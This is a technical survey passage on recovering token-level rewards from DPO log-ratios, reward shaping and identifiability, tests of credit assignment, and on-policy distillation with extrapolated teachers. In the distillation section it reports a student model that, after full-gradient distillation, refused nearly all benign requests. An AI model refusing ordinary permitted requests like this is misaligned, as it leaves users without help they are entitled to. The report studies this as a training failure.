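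The zero value also makes the sign of a single log-ratio easy to misread. In any state, the log-ratios average to −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π*) when the token is sampled from the reference model, and to β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) when it is sampled from the trained policy. For the first token of the original example, these averages are −0.223 and 0.193. Choosing B first gives a log-ratio of −0.916, even though its original reward was zero, because choosing A first leads to better responses.

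Rafailov and colleagues use the first average to explain why DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred responses. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on those responses before running DPO. The responses then resemble samples from the reference model, so their average log-ratio has to fall below zero as the policy moves away from the reference model.

### Where the reward was paid

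You can't tell from the log-ratios which tokens the reward was originally placed on. The original and early-payment rewards from the earlier table give every response the same total, so people would make the same choices under either, and DPO would train the same policy.

*From r to Q* states that DPO can learn "any dense reward function", and Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) repeat the claim in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*. The claim is true in the sense that DPO can represent the preferences and the soft optimum of any token-level reward. But DPO can't recover that reward itself, because only one reward in each equivalence class is a log-ratio.

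The distinction matters when someone uses the scores to rank tokens. In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) treat each log-ratio as the token's contribution to the response's reward. They train a second model on only the highest-scoring tokens of preferred responses and the lowest-scoring tokens of rejected ones, 30% in total. In the example, the log-ratios rank the first A in AA above the second, but the original reward goes entirely to the second. Neither ranking is wrong, because "contribution" has more than one meaning. The log-ratio measures how much a token improves the prospects of a policy that continues soft-optimally.

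This measure also depends on β and the reference model, even when the preferences stay the same. The table shows exact DPO solutions for the same preferences under three settings.

| Setting | A first | B first | A after A | B after A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, uniform reference | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.405 | −0.693 |
| β = 0.5, uniform reference | 0.322 | −1.176 | 0.294 | −0.805 |
| β = 1, reference writes A after A 80% of the time | 0.517 | −1.131 | 0.143 | −0.956 |

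In every row, AA scores ln 3 higher than AB and ln 6 higher than BA, as the preferences require. But the reward for the second A is 0.405 with the uniform reference and 0.143 when the reference model was already likely to write it. Part of the credit moves to the first token, because that token now leads to a good continuation more reliably.

Inferring rewards from a language model's logits, the raw scores it converts into token probabilities, would add another ambiguity. Rafailov and colleagues show that the logits can be treated as the Q-values of some reward. But adding 5 to every logit in one state raises that state's soft value by 5β without changing the probabilities. The inferred reward for entering the state then falls by 5β, and the rewards for leaving it rise by 5β. Log-ratios avoid this ambiguity because they use normalized probabilities.

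### Two gaps in the token-level argument

*From r to Q* extends DPO's equivalence classes to token rewards in its Definition 1. Two token rewards r and r' are equivalent if some potential Φ satisfies r'(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s') − Φ(s). Because prefixes form a tree and the definition sets no condition on Φ at the end of a response, the difference between any two token rewards can be written this way, so all token rewards fall into a single class.

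Adding 100 to the reward for finishing the response BB would still give an equivalent reward under Definition 1, even though people whose preferences follow the new reward would choose BB over AA almost every time.

The paper's Theorem 1 includes the missing condition, that V is zero in every terminal state. The derivation uses V as its potential, so it is sound. If Definition 1 placed the same condition on Φ, it would match DPO's original definition, because the totals of equivalent token rewards would differ only by a function of the prompt.

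The second gap is that *From r to Q* cites the 1999 theorem for the invariance of the optimum, but that theorem covers only hard optima. Watson et al. and Scherer et al. also rely on it for their regularized problems. The soft version proved earlier fills the gap. So does the calculation that gives the log-ratio reward a soft value of zero, since π_ref · exp(r/β) then equals π*.

### Conditions for recovering the right class

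The derivation describes an exact minimum of the DPO loss with unlimited data. A network may not reach that minimum, and the failure can't be detected from its log-ratios, because every policy with positive probabilities is soft-optimal for some reward.

Yang and colleagues argue that a DPO model trained on a random subset of the data underestimates rewards on average. To prove this, they assume that the policies trained on all possible subsets average to the policy trained on the full dataset. This need not be true, even though random sampling makes the subsets representative, because DPO's fit is not linear in the data.

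The comparisons also have to connect all the responses. Suppose the dataset compares AA only with AB, and BA only with BB. The first token's log-ratio cancels in both comparisons, so a policy that starts with A 99% of the time fits as well as one that does so 1% of the time, and the log-ratio of a first A could be 0.683 or −3.912. In practice, the value would depend on the network's starting weights and how it generalizes. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) explains that, for a closely related loss with finite data, many policies can reach the same minimum, including some that favor actions absent from the dataset.

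Estimating the size of a gap requires repeated or noisy choices. If everyone in the dataset chooses AA over AB, the loss keeps falling as the gap between them grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. If a dataset has only one label per pair, it doesn't directly measure how often people would disagree, so the size of the fitted gap depends on similar pairs and on when training stops.

Any total reward can be written as a sum over tokens, since one can place the whole reward on the last token. However, the Bradley–Terry model can't represent some preferences, such as those of a group that usually prefers a first response to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

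Both responses must also answer the same prompt, or V(x) wouldn't cancel. Each log-ratio total is measured from its own prompt's soft value, so a response with a total of 2 isn't necessarily better than a response to another prompt with a total of 1.

Finally, β must be the same for every token. Zhang and colleagues multiply log π(a|s) in the DPO loss by a weight λ that varies between tokens, so that a model that describes images attends more to details it tends to miss. They show that the modified log-ratio equals Q(s, a) − V(s) − β(λ − E[λ]), where E averages over tokens the optimal policy would choose. The last term doesn't telescope when the log-ratios are summed over a response, so the difference between two responses' totals can be larger or smaller than the difference between their rewards. Fitting these totals to people's choices therefore doesn't in general recover the class of the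 reward behind those choices.

### Summed reward or regret

The Bradley–Terry model above assumes that people compare total rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that this poorly describes how people compare short clips of behavior. Suppose an agent loses 1 for every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps toward the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both total −2, but most people would presumably prefer the first.

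The alternative is that people compare regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behavior. For predictable transitions, it is

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end)).

A clip's regret is the negative of the sum of its advantages, Q − V. The clip that approaches the goal has a regret of 0, and the other clip has a regret of 4.

Knox and colleagues had online workers choose between clips of a delivery vehicle in a grid world. The vehicle earned rewards for coins and for reaching its destination, and incurred penalties for roadblocks and sheep. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than summed reward did, and rewards fitted with the regret model led to policies that better matched their preferences. The regret model assumes that people can recognize good behavior, which the researchers expect to be less true where people lack expertise. A grid world is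 also much easier to judge than a long mathematical argument.

The two views make the same predictions for complete responses to one prompt. V is zero at the end of each response and V(x) is the same for all of them, so the difference in regret is the difference in total reward. DPO and its log-ratios therefore don't depend on which view is right.

The views differ for unfinished responses. Hejna and colleagues use the soft version of regret, in which each advantage is a log-ratio. The table compares the two models on fragments A and B, using the four equivalent rewards from the earlier example.

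| Reward | A preferred to B, summed reward | A preferred to B, soft regret |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 80% |
| Early payment | 80% | 80% |
| Early penalty | 3% | 80% |
| Log-ratio | 80% | 80% |

People's choices between fragments would show where the reward was placed if they compared summed rewards, but not if they compare regret, because potentials cancel from Q − V. Knox and colleagues prove that regret makes the reward identifiable, but only in the sense of recovering a reward with the same set of optimal policies, not necessarily the original reward.

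Under the regret model, the compared fragments also don't need to share a prompt or be finished responses, because each fragment's total log-ratio is already minus its regret and no terms have to cancel between fragments. Hejna and colleagues used this to train simulated robot arms on comparisons of short clips, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method matched earlier reinforcement learning methods while running 1.6 times faster with a quarter of the parameters. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on the same regret model, with a reference policy in the log-ratio.

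*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) treats each reply as one action in a longer conversation with a user. Under the summed-reward view, a preference for a reply reflects only its immediate reward, so a model trained to maximize that reward ignores later turns. Under the regret view, the preference already reflects how the reply affects the rest of the conversation, so the best reply is the one with the highest learned score. The training code is the same under both views. Whether the score accounts for later turns depends on whether the people comparing replies consider them.

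The same paper examines what happens when a developer fits a summed-reward model to choices that reflect regret, then uses the fitted function as a reward even though it approximates the advantage. If the fit is exact, this doesn't change which policies are optimal without regularization. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero, so every state has an optimal value of zero under this reward, and the optimal policies are the same for any discount factor.

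This may not hold when the fit is approximate. If the best action's score is slightly above zero everywhere, an agent may gain by never finishing, and if it is below zero, the agent may finish too soon. In 1,080 grid-world runs, Knox and colleagues compared choosing the action with the highest learned score to treating the scores as rewards and planning ahead. Performance differed in 75 runs. In 73 of them, they had correctly predicted the better method from whether the agent could collect a positive total by going in a circle.

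Generated text never returns to an earlier state, so a policy can't gain reward by looping, but a constant error in every token's reward would similarly favor long or short responses. A log-ratio can't have this constant error in every state, because adding the same amount to every token's log-ratio would make the policy's probabilities sum to something other than 1.

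## Testing whether recovered rewards assign credit well

If a policy is exactly soft-optimal for some reward, its log-ratios provably belong to that reward's equivalence class. Experiments are needed to tell whether a trained model's log-ratios mark the tokens that made a response good or bad. Early papers offered a few illustrations. Newer tests are larger and mostly less favorable, but some of them use a standard that even an exactly optimal policy's log-ratios would not meet.

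### Why the optimum doesn't fix token rankings

Shaping can move reward from one token to the next without changing the total or the soft optimum. If it moves enough, the two tokens swap places when ranked by reward.

Suppose a reader of the two-token example judges that the first token of the response AB is good and the second is a mistake. The log-ratio reward gives the tokens 0.47 and −0.69, which matches this judgment. The original outcome reward gives them 0 and 0.69, so the mistake has the higher score. The log-ratio reward would therefore pass a test against human labels of faulty steps and the outcome reward would fail it, although both have the same soft optimum.

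Two kinds of evaluation are immune to this. One compares the total scores of complete responses to the same prompt, where potentials cancel. The other compares each log-ratio with the value it would have at the exact optimum. For an outcome reward, working back from the last token with the soft Bellman equations shows that exp(V(s)/β) is the average of exp(R/β) over the reference model's continuations of s. At the optimum, therefore,

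β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = β log(E_ref[exp(R/β) | s, a] / E_ref[exp(R/β) | s]).

The right side uses only total rewards and samples from the reference model, so shifting a potential can't change it. In the example, exp(R) averages 4 after a first A and 2.5 from the prompt, which gives ln(4/2.5) = 0.47, as before.

For a math problem where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the formula depends only on how often the reference model succeeds when it continues from just before the step and from just after it. The table applies the formula with β = 0.1 to invented steps.

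| Step | Reference model's success rate | Exact log-ratio | Likely human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a promising method | 20% → 40% | 0.069 | Correct |
| Finds the key substitution | 40% → 80% | 0.069 | Correct |
| Does routine arithmetic | 80% → 80% | 0 | Correct |
| Makes a slip it will often catch | 80% → 60% | −0.029 | Faulty |
| Makes a fatal error | 60% → 0% | −0.949 | Faulty |
| Makes another error afterwards | 0% → 0% | 0 | Faulty |

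The routine step and the last error get the same score because neither changes the chance of success. Exact log-ratios measure changes in that chance, so they can't reproduce labels that mark each step as right or wrong.

An evaluator can check how log-ratios rank the possible next tokens in a state without knowing the size of the reward. If the log-ratios are exact, they rank the tokens by the reference model's success rate after each one, as long as a correct answer earns a positive reward. The check takes a lot of compute because every candidate token needs many sampled continuations, and it works poorly where the reference model rarely succeeds.

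### The first illustrations

*From r to Q* (Rafailov et al., 2024) gives only one example, a summary of a Reddit post about a job, with errors introduced in the position and the salary. The log-ratios of a DPO-trained model were low on the altered words and changed little elsewhere. At the first altered word, the preceding text is the same in both versions, so this compares two tokens in the same state, as a fair test should.

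The beam-search gains described earlier came from Pythia 2.8B on 256 test prompts. Beam search ranks continuations by the policy's probabilities, which are the same for every reward in the class. The gains therefore don't show that the credit falls on the right tokens.

### Line breaks and key figures

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, trained two token-level reward models from Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the same pairs of correct and incorrect math solutions. One was a DPO model, whose log-ratios served as token rewards, and the other was their own Q-function reward model (Q-RM). In an example from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the DPO model gave large rewards to line breaks in both the correct and the incorrect solution and did not pick out the dollar amounts that mattered. Q-RM gave a high score to a correct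 "0.05" and a low one to a wrong "$135".

Some of this could happen at an exact optimum. A probability can't exceed 1, so a token's log-ratio can't exceed −β log π_ref(a|s). With β = 0.2, the value that Chen and colleagues used, a correct number that the reference model writes 95% of the time can score at most about 0.01. The credit goes to earlier tokens that made the right calculation likely. The training solutions also came from nine models of very different strength, which may well format their work differently, so line breaks may also have predicted correctness.

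The missing penalty on a wrong figure is harder to explain. If the figure turned a likely success into a failure, its log-ratio at the exact optimum would be strongly negative. So unless earlier tokens had already made the error inevitable, the DPO model was far from the optimum at that token.

Q-RM has the same ambiguity. Its derivation treats a network's logits, Z(s, a), as soft Q-values, but the final loss only compares the average Z over one response with the average over the other, less a fixed margin. Adding Φ(s') − Φ(s) to every Z, with Φ zero at the prompt and at the end, changes neither average. The loss therefore doesn't determine which tokens get credit, so Q-RM's more intuitive scores must come from how the network generalizes.

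The gap arises because Chen and colleagues drop the term that turns logits into probabilities. They argue that the term matters little when the optimal policy is nearly deterministic, and they measured an average entropy of only about 0.078 for Llama-2-70B-Chat on such problems. But this argument covers only part of the term. The rest depends on the largest logit in each state, and they replace it with a constant.

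On held-out pairs of GSM8K solutions, the DPO model ranked responses more accurately than Q-RM. The ranking compares total rewards, so potentials can't explain the difference. Yet Q-RM worked better for training. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, reached 72.1% on GSM8K and 34.5% on the harder MATH problems using Q-RM, compared with 68.5% and 26.6% using the DPO log-ratios. Accurate totals evidently don't guarantee useful token scores. But the training results don't isolate credit assignment, because the update used each Q-RM score in place of the whole return from that token onward, which could matter as much as how credit is distributed across tokens.

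### Paraphrased responses

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested totals directly in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They compared two ways to score a complete response with the same language model. An explicit reward model applies a linear layer to the network's internal representation of the response. An implicit reward model uses the total log-ratio. The researchers trained both on the same pairs with the same loss.

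In a controlled experiment, prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and four responses expressing agreement were always preferred to four expressing disagreement. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these responses perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, averaged over four small language models and three runs of each. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models were consistently ranking the reworded disagreement above the reworded agreement.

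Razin and colleagues trace this to how each model learns. An update to an explicit model raises the scores of all responses whose internal representations resemble that of the preferred response, even if the wording differs. In an implicit model, raising the probability of one token lowers the total probability of the others in the same state. Training a model to begin with "Yes" can therefore lower the score of "Sure", and the effect is strongest for plausible alternatives. They prove that, for one-token responses and fixed internal representations, training an implicit model never changes the difference in reward between two tokens absent from the data, so accuracy on such tokens stays at 50%.

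The test compares total rewards, so the failure comes from poor data coverage rather than from potentials. The training pairs don't constrain how the policy ranks the paraphrases, and the trained policy ranks them backwards. The explicit models had the same gap in their data but ranked the paraphrases more accurately.

The researchers also trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences between chat responses. They used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. The explicit models were usually more accurate on these versions and on the original test set. The implicit models did about as well or better on math and code, which differ from the training data in subject as well as wording, so their weakness is specific to changes of wording.

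Razin and colleagues found evidence against another explanation for the gap, that an implicit model has to learn to write good responses in order to recognize them. They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. An implicit model based on Pythia-1B couldn't generate a single valid route, but it identified the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model.

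This is possible because a log-ratio measures probability relative to the reference model. They prove that a model can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one while raising the total probability of correct responses by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference model finds a valid route once in a trillion attempts, the trained model would find one only about once in 45 million attempts.

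### Rewards from ordinary training

Two papers from 2025 recover rewards without any preference data. They treat the text that a language model learns to predict as the work of a soft-optimal writer with an entropy bonus. Predicting the next token then amounts to fitting that writer's soft Q-values, with the model's logits in the role of Q. Without a reference policy, the earlier formula for the reward becomes

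r(s, a) = β log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s').

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) keep both V terms and calculate them from the logits. The individual token rewards are therefore partly arbitrary, because of the ambiguity of logits noted earlier. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the true token reward can't be identified, and they analyze comparisons between complete responses instead. Over a complete response, the V terms cancel except at the prompt, which leaves the log-probability of the response. In theory, their score is higher for whichever response is more probable under the model.

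This worked surprisingly well on RM-Bench, a set of response pairs for testing reward models. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the score picked the better response an average of 70.2% of the time. The best of three other methods that need no reward training reached 64.6% with the same model, and the best of four trained reward models reached 70.1%. But a writer can be soft-optimal for sounding natural without being soft-optimal for being correct, and accuracy varied widely by subject. It was 91.2% on safety and 84.7% on chat, but only 56.7% on math and 53.2% on code, where guessing would give 50%.

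The score also depends on the instructions that precede the conversation. On pairs that reflect academic preferences, it ranked the responses correctly 76.9% of the time when the instructions described an academic reader, and 32.0% when they described a reader interested in literature and art. The model therefore contains a different reward for each set of instructions, and anyone using it has to choose the right instructions.

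Li, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in predicted preferences is at most βHε/2, where H is the length of the response and ε is the largest error in any token's log-probability. For a 500-token response with β = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2.5. The error is a difference between probabilities and can't exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) start from a model trained by supervised fine-tuning to reproduce example responses. They remove the V terms, which is a valid potential shift because V is zero at the end. This leaves log π, which is never positive, so its sum favors short responses. To correct for this, they subtract the log-probability under a checkpoint from halfway through fine-tuning.

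That subtraction changes the totals of different responses by different amounts, so it isn't a potential shift. It exactly corrects for replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty toward the halfway checkpoint. The result is a log-ratio reward with β = 1, whose soft optimum under that penalty is the fine-tuned model. This reward credits tokens that became more likely in the second half of fine-tuning, whether or not they helped answer the question.

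Li, Vu and colleagues illustrated the reward by altering a solution to a problem about overtime pay. Someone earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for another 5. The altered solution multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2 and got $510 instead of $460. The reward was low at the first digit of 2.2 and changed little elsewhere, apart from a lower score for the wrong final answer. As with the altered summary, the comparison is fair at the point where the texts diverge, but it is only one example. The "5" for the overtime hours scored well, although the solution skipped the subtraction 45 − 40. A grader who requires every step to be shown would count that against the reward, and the equivalence class doesn't determine whether the grader is right.

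To test the two changes to the reward separately, the researchers trained policies with each version of the reward and had GPT-4o compare their responses with those of the fine-tuned model. Across four language models and three benchmarks, restoring the V terms lowered the win rate by about 2 to 9 percentage points, and removing the halfway checkpoint lowered it by 10 to 20. In theory, the V terms do not change the soft optimum, so their effect comes from training. Removing the checkpoint changes the optimum as well.

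*Beyond Imitation* also proves that the error in the recovered reward is at most a constant times the error in the policy. The proof assumes a strongly convex penalty on rewards, which singles out one reward from the class. The paper's argument that fine-tuning learns a reward assumes no such penalty, so the proof doesn't cover the rewards recovered that way.

### Three checks on a likelihood ratio

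Some training methods take a log-ratio from a model that never went through preference training. In on-policy self-distillation, a model writes a solution, and a copy of the model rescores every token after seeing a hint, such as the correct answer or a critique. The token's score is its log-probability with the hint minus its log-probability without it. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, propose three checks before treating such scores as credit: whether the score tracks success, whether the hint was written from the solution being scored, and how the training loss uses the score.

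Like any policy with positive probabilities, the copy with the hint is soft-optimal for some reward, but that reward may measure resemblance to text that usually follows such a hint. Nguyen and colleagues describe one case in which a log-ratio does rank tokens by their value. In that case, the two distributions give the true probability of each token among solutions that will succeed and among solutions that will fail, so by Bayes' rule their log-ratio is the change in the log-odds of success after choosing the token. A helpful hint and a misleading one are not guaranteed to produce those two distributions.

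Ranking tokens correctly may not be enough. For every small change in the policy to affect the expected score in proportion to its effect on success, the score must equal the token's expected outcome times a positive constant, plus an offset. The constant and offset may vary by state. If three tokens have expected outcomes of 0, 1 and 2, scores of 0, 1 and 4 rank them correctly but overstate the third token's advantage.

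The first check used gpt-oss-20b on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Another language model wrote a helpful and a misleading explanation for each solution, and the score compared each token's probability after the helpful explanation with its probability after the misleading one. A randomly chosen correct solution outscored a randomly chosen incorrect one only 50.5% of the time, and 47.4% after an adjustment for length. A separate model with the same inputs picked the better solution about 94% of the time, so the inputs contained the necessary information.

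The check gave a different result for Qwen3-8B on biology questions, where the hint was just the correct answer. The corresponding figures were 92.4% without extended reasoning and 81.3% with it. Self-distillation then raised accuracy from 31.5% to 58.3% without extended reasoning and from 26.3% to 54.3% with it. The two experiments differ in model, subject, hint and form of score, so they don't show which difference changed the result.

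Nguyen and colleagues argue that accurate token credit must at least separate correct from incorrect solutions. In the AIME test, they first subtracted from each token's score the average score over the model's possible next tokens. If the remaining scores had the same scale in every state, accurate scores would be proportional to the change in the success rate at each token, and their sum would separate correct from incorrect solutions. But the scale may vary by state, and they also capped large scores. The AIME result is therefore strong evidence against the scores as implemented, but it doesn't prove that every token ranking was wrong.

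Subtracting the average is harmless when each score weights only its own token's update, but it isn't a potential shift and can change which response has the higher total. On the biology questions, the subtraction reduced the two figures from 92.4% to 75.1% and from 81.3% to 62.6%.

The second check concerns hints written after reading the solution. Such a hint may only describe the solution, and the score can then reward agreement with that description. In a separate comparison on AIME, hints written from the solution being scored separated correct from incorrect solutions 58.8% of the time. With hints written from a different solution to the same problem, the figure was 51.2% for one type of hint and 41.6% for another. Comparing only solutions to the same problem raised the second figure to 58.7%. Changing the source of the hint therefore did not give a reliable score.

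Totals are also hard to compare across different hints, just as they are across different prompts. On AIME, every solution could have its own hint, but on the biology questions, all solutions to a question shared the same hint, so their totals did not have this problem.

A simpler score, which compared the helpful hint with no hint, averaged −0.033 per token on correct solutions and −0.050 on incorrect ones. The small gap between these averages is more informative than their sign. Nguyen and colleagues count the negative score for correct solutions as a failure, but, as noted earlier, log-ratios average below zero when the tokens come from the model in the denominator, at least if the hint doesn't depend on those tokens.

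For the third check, the researchers added the AIME scores to the outcome reward in five ways. Final accuracy was between 24.2% and 33.9%, compared with 64.2% for training on outcomes alone. In a separate analysis, the 10% of tokens where the model was most uncertain received 57 to 71% of the total weight. Any log-ratio concentrates weight to some extent, because a token the model was already almost certain to write can't score far above zero. This concentration becomes a problem when the model is uncertain about the wording rather than the mathematics. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Harne and colleagues in which much of the training signal from hinted models fell on punctuation and common function words, similar to the line breaks in the GSM8K example.

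## Reusing recovered rewards in another training run

A developer who recovers a log-ratio reward from one model can use it to train another model or to train the same model again. The optimum of the new run depends on its KL coefficient and reference policy. If neither has changed, the optimum is the policy of the model the reward came from.

### A new KL coefficient

Let π₁ be the model that supplied the reward, with reference π_ref and coefficient β. Its log-ratios add up to β log(π₁(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over a complete response. Putting this total into the formula for the soft optimum, with a new KL coefficient β', gives

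π_new(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · (π₁(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^(β/β') / Z(x),

where Z(x) is a sum over all complete responses. When β' = β, the exponent is 1, π_ref cancels and the optimum is π₁. A larger β' gives a policy between π_ref and π₁, and a smaller β' gives one that goes further than π₁ in the same direction.

If π₁ is exactly soft-optimal for an outcome reward R, its log-ratios sum to R minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The new run then has the same optimum as training on R with coefficient β'.

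It is tempting to apply the formula to each token's probabilities separately, because that needs no sum over responses. The result is only an approximation, as the two-token example shows:

| Response | π₁ | Exact optimum, β' = β/2 | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.600 | 0.857 | 0.847 |
| AB | 0.200 | 0.095 | 0.094 |
| BA | 0.100 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| BB | 0.100 | 0.024 | 0.029 |

The token rule gives odds of 16 to 1 for starting with A, but the exact odds are 20 to 1. The missing factor of 1.25 is the sum of π_ref · (π₁/π_ref)² over the tokens that can follow A. After B, the same sum is 1. With the original β and reference, every such sum is 1, so the token rule is exact. A new β makes the soft values differ between states, and the token rule leaves them out.

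These factors multiply over a long response. Suppose one token leads to 100 further tokens with a factor of 1.05 each, and another leads to text on which π₁ and π_ref agree. The exact optimum then favors the first token about 130 times more strongly than the token rule does.

*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves a matching result for a student that merges several teachers by taking a weighted geometric mean of their probabilities. The exact policy multiplies each token's score by the sum of later scores over all possible continuations. When β' is larger than β, π_new is such a mean, with weight β/β' on π₁ and the rest on π_ref.

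### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes responses, and a teacher model supplies its own probability for each token. Training minimizes KL(π ‖ π₁), where π₁ is now the teacher. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, rewrite this objective with an arbitrary reference policy:

−KL(π ‖ π₁) = E[log(π₁(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] − KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Distillation is therefore KL-regularized training on the teacher's log-ratio reward, with the reward and the KL penalty weighted equally. The optimal policy is the teacher, regardless of which reference policy is used.

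The exact gradient credits each token with the teacher-to-student log-ratios of that token and all later ones. Many trainers credit a token only with its own log-ratio, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) contrasts this discount, which changes the objective, with subtracting a baseline that depends only on the text so far, which leaves the average update unchanged. The discount does make updates less noisy. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives worst-case variance bounds that grow with the fourth power of the response length when tokens are also credited with later log-ratios, and with its square when they are not.

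For plain distillation, both updates have the teacher as a stopping point, because all log-ratios are zero once the student matches it. But they can take very different routes. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, show that the full update at a given state equals a token update toward an altered teacher, proportional to

π₁(a|s) · exp(−D(s, a)),

where D(s, a) is the KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's continuations after token a. In effect, −D is the value of the next state under the student's current policy. Early in training, that value mostly reflects what the student has not yet learned, so the update avoids tokens that lead to unfamiliar text even if the teacher prefers them.

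Strauss and colleagues illustrate this with responses made of As and Bs, where only a string of As is correct. The teacher almost always writes A, but if the first token is B, it picks every later token at random. The student starts by picking every token at random, so it already matches the teacher after a first B. For 15 tokens and a teacher error rate of 10⁻⁴, the divergence after a first A is about 55, while the teacher's log-odds in favor of A are only 9.2. The full update therefore pushes the student toward B as the first token. They prove that when the error rate shrinks exponentially in the length L, the full update needs a number of steps exponential in L², while token updates need on the order of L log L.

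They found a similar effect in language models. A Qwen3-1.7B student learned from a Qwen3-8B teacher on 6,000 requests, half of them harmful. The teacher refused 17.5% of the benign requests, but the student trained with the full update refused nearly all of them. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the two models' predictions differ little once a refusal begins. Token updates moved the student's refusal rates toward the teacher's. The full update can also help when text that both models already predict similarly leads to correct answers by an easier method than the one the teacher uses most often.

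Ignoring later tokens doesn't prevent every failure. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) used token updates to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-4B as the teacher. Afterwards, 99.4% of the student's responses hit the 8,192-token limit and 38% were severely repetitive, compared with 2.1% and 0% for the teacher. The teacher rarely starts repeating itself, but it gave high scores to the student's repetitive text. Since the optimum is essentially the teacher, the fault lies in the training process. Excluding responses that hit the limit from the updates raised average accuracy by 3.08 percentage points.

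In two successful runs, the same researchers found that distillation made correct answers more frequent but did not enable the student to solve new problems. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, the student's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. After up to 1,024 samples per problem and a manual check, the researchers found no problem that only the trained student could solve.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) object in *OPPO* that token updates treat each log-ratio separately from the earlier evidence and the final outcome. They score each token with and without the correct answer in the prompt, and add up the log-ratios to get a running estimate V of the chance of success. Each token's credit is roughly its log-ratio times V(1 − V), so tokens count most while the outcome is still uncertain.

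### Extrapolating beyond a teacher

The formula for a new KL coefficient implies that a student could surpass its teacher if β/β' is above 1. Yang and colleagues apply this by multiplying the log-ratio reward by a weight that plays the role of β/β'. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time, the teacher solves it 50% of the time, and the teacher is exactly soft-optimal for correctness. Training the teacher multiplied the odds of success by 4. A weight of 1.25 multiplies them by 4^1.25 ≈ 5.7, which raises the success rate to 59%. If the teacher isn't soft-optimal for correctness, the larger weight also amplifies whatever else changed during its training.

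The researchers trained a math teacher and a coding teacher from Qwen3-4B with GRPO, then distilled each back into the original model. They averaged accuracy over four math competitions and three coding benchmarks.

| Model | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4% | 52.4% |
| Teacher | 46.0% | 61.2% |
| Distillation, weight 1 | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| Distillation, weight 1.25 | 48.0% | 62.1% |

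Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning brought the math teacher only to 46.9%, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain at a weight of 1.25. Weights below 1 gave accuracy and response lengths between those of the original model and the teacher. At 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy could fall. The paper's formula for the optimum omits the normalizing constant, and its update ignores later tokens. With a weight other than 1, the update moves the model toward the token-by-token approximation rather than the optimum over whole responses.

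*The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method on four other student–teacher pairs and got worse results. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of competition problems, with three training runs per distillation method.

| Starting model | Before training | Teacher | Weight 1 | Weight 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 39.0% | 55.3% | 52.9% | 49.9% |
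| Qwen3-4B | 62.8% | 65.6% | 59.2% | 48.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.0% | 13.0% | 1.1% | 7.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.1% | 18.0% | 12.9% | 12.2% |

They attribute the failures to noise. The update scores only the token the student sampled, and the part of the variance that comes from extrapolation grows with (weight − 1)². They measured a 12.6-fold increase in the variance of a token's score when the weight doubled from 1 to 2. This noise doesn't move the optimum, and a trainer can reduce it by averaging over several candidate tokens. But noise from extrapolation can't be the whole explanation, because plain distillation also left three of the four students worse than before training, and on Llama the larger weight did better than plain distillation.

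The paper's own method extrapolates the change in the network's internal representations. It slightly exceeded the teacher's average on all four pairs, but on three of them the margin was no larger than the typical variation between runs.

In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) train a copy of a model on one batch of responses for many more steps than usual, then use the log-ratio between the copy and the original as a token reward for training the original. A clipped update limits how far the original can move. The resulting model matched or beat the copy, with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model.

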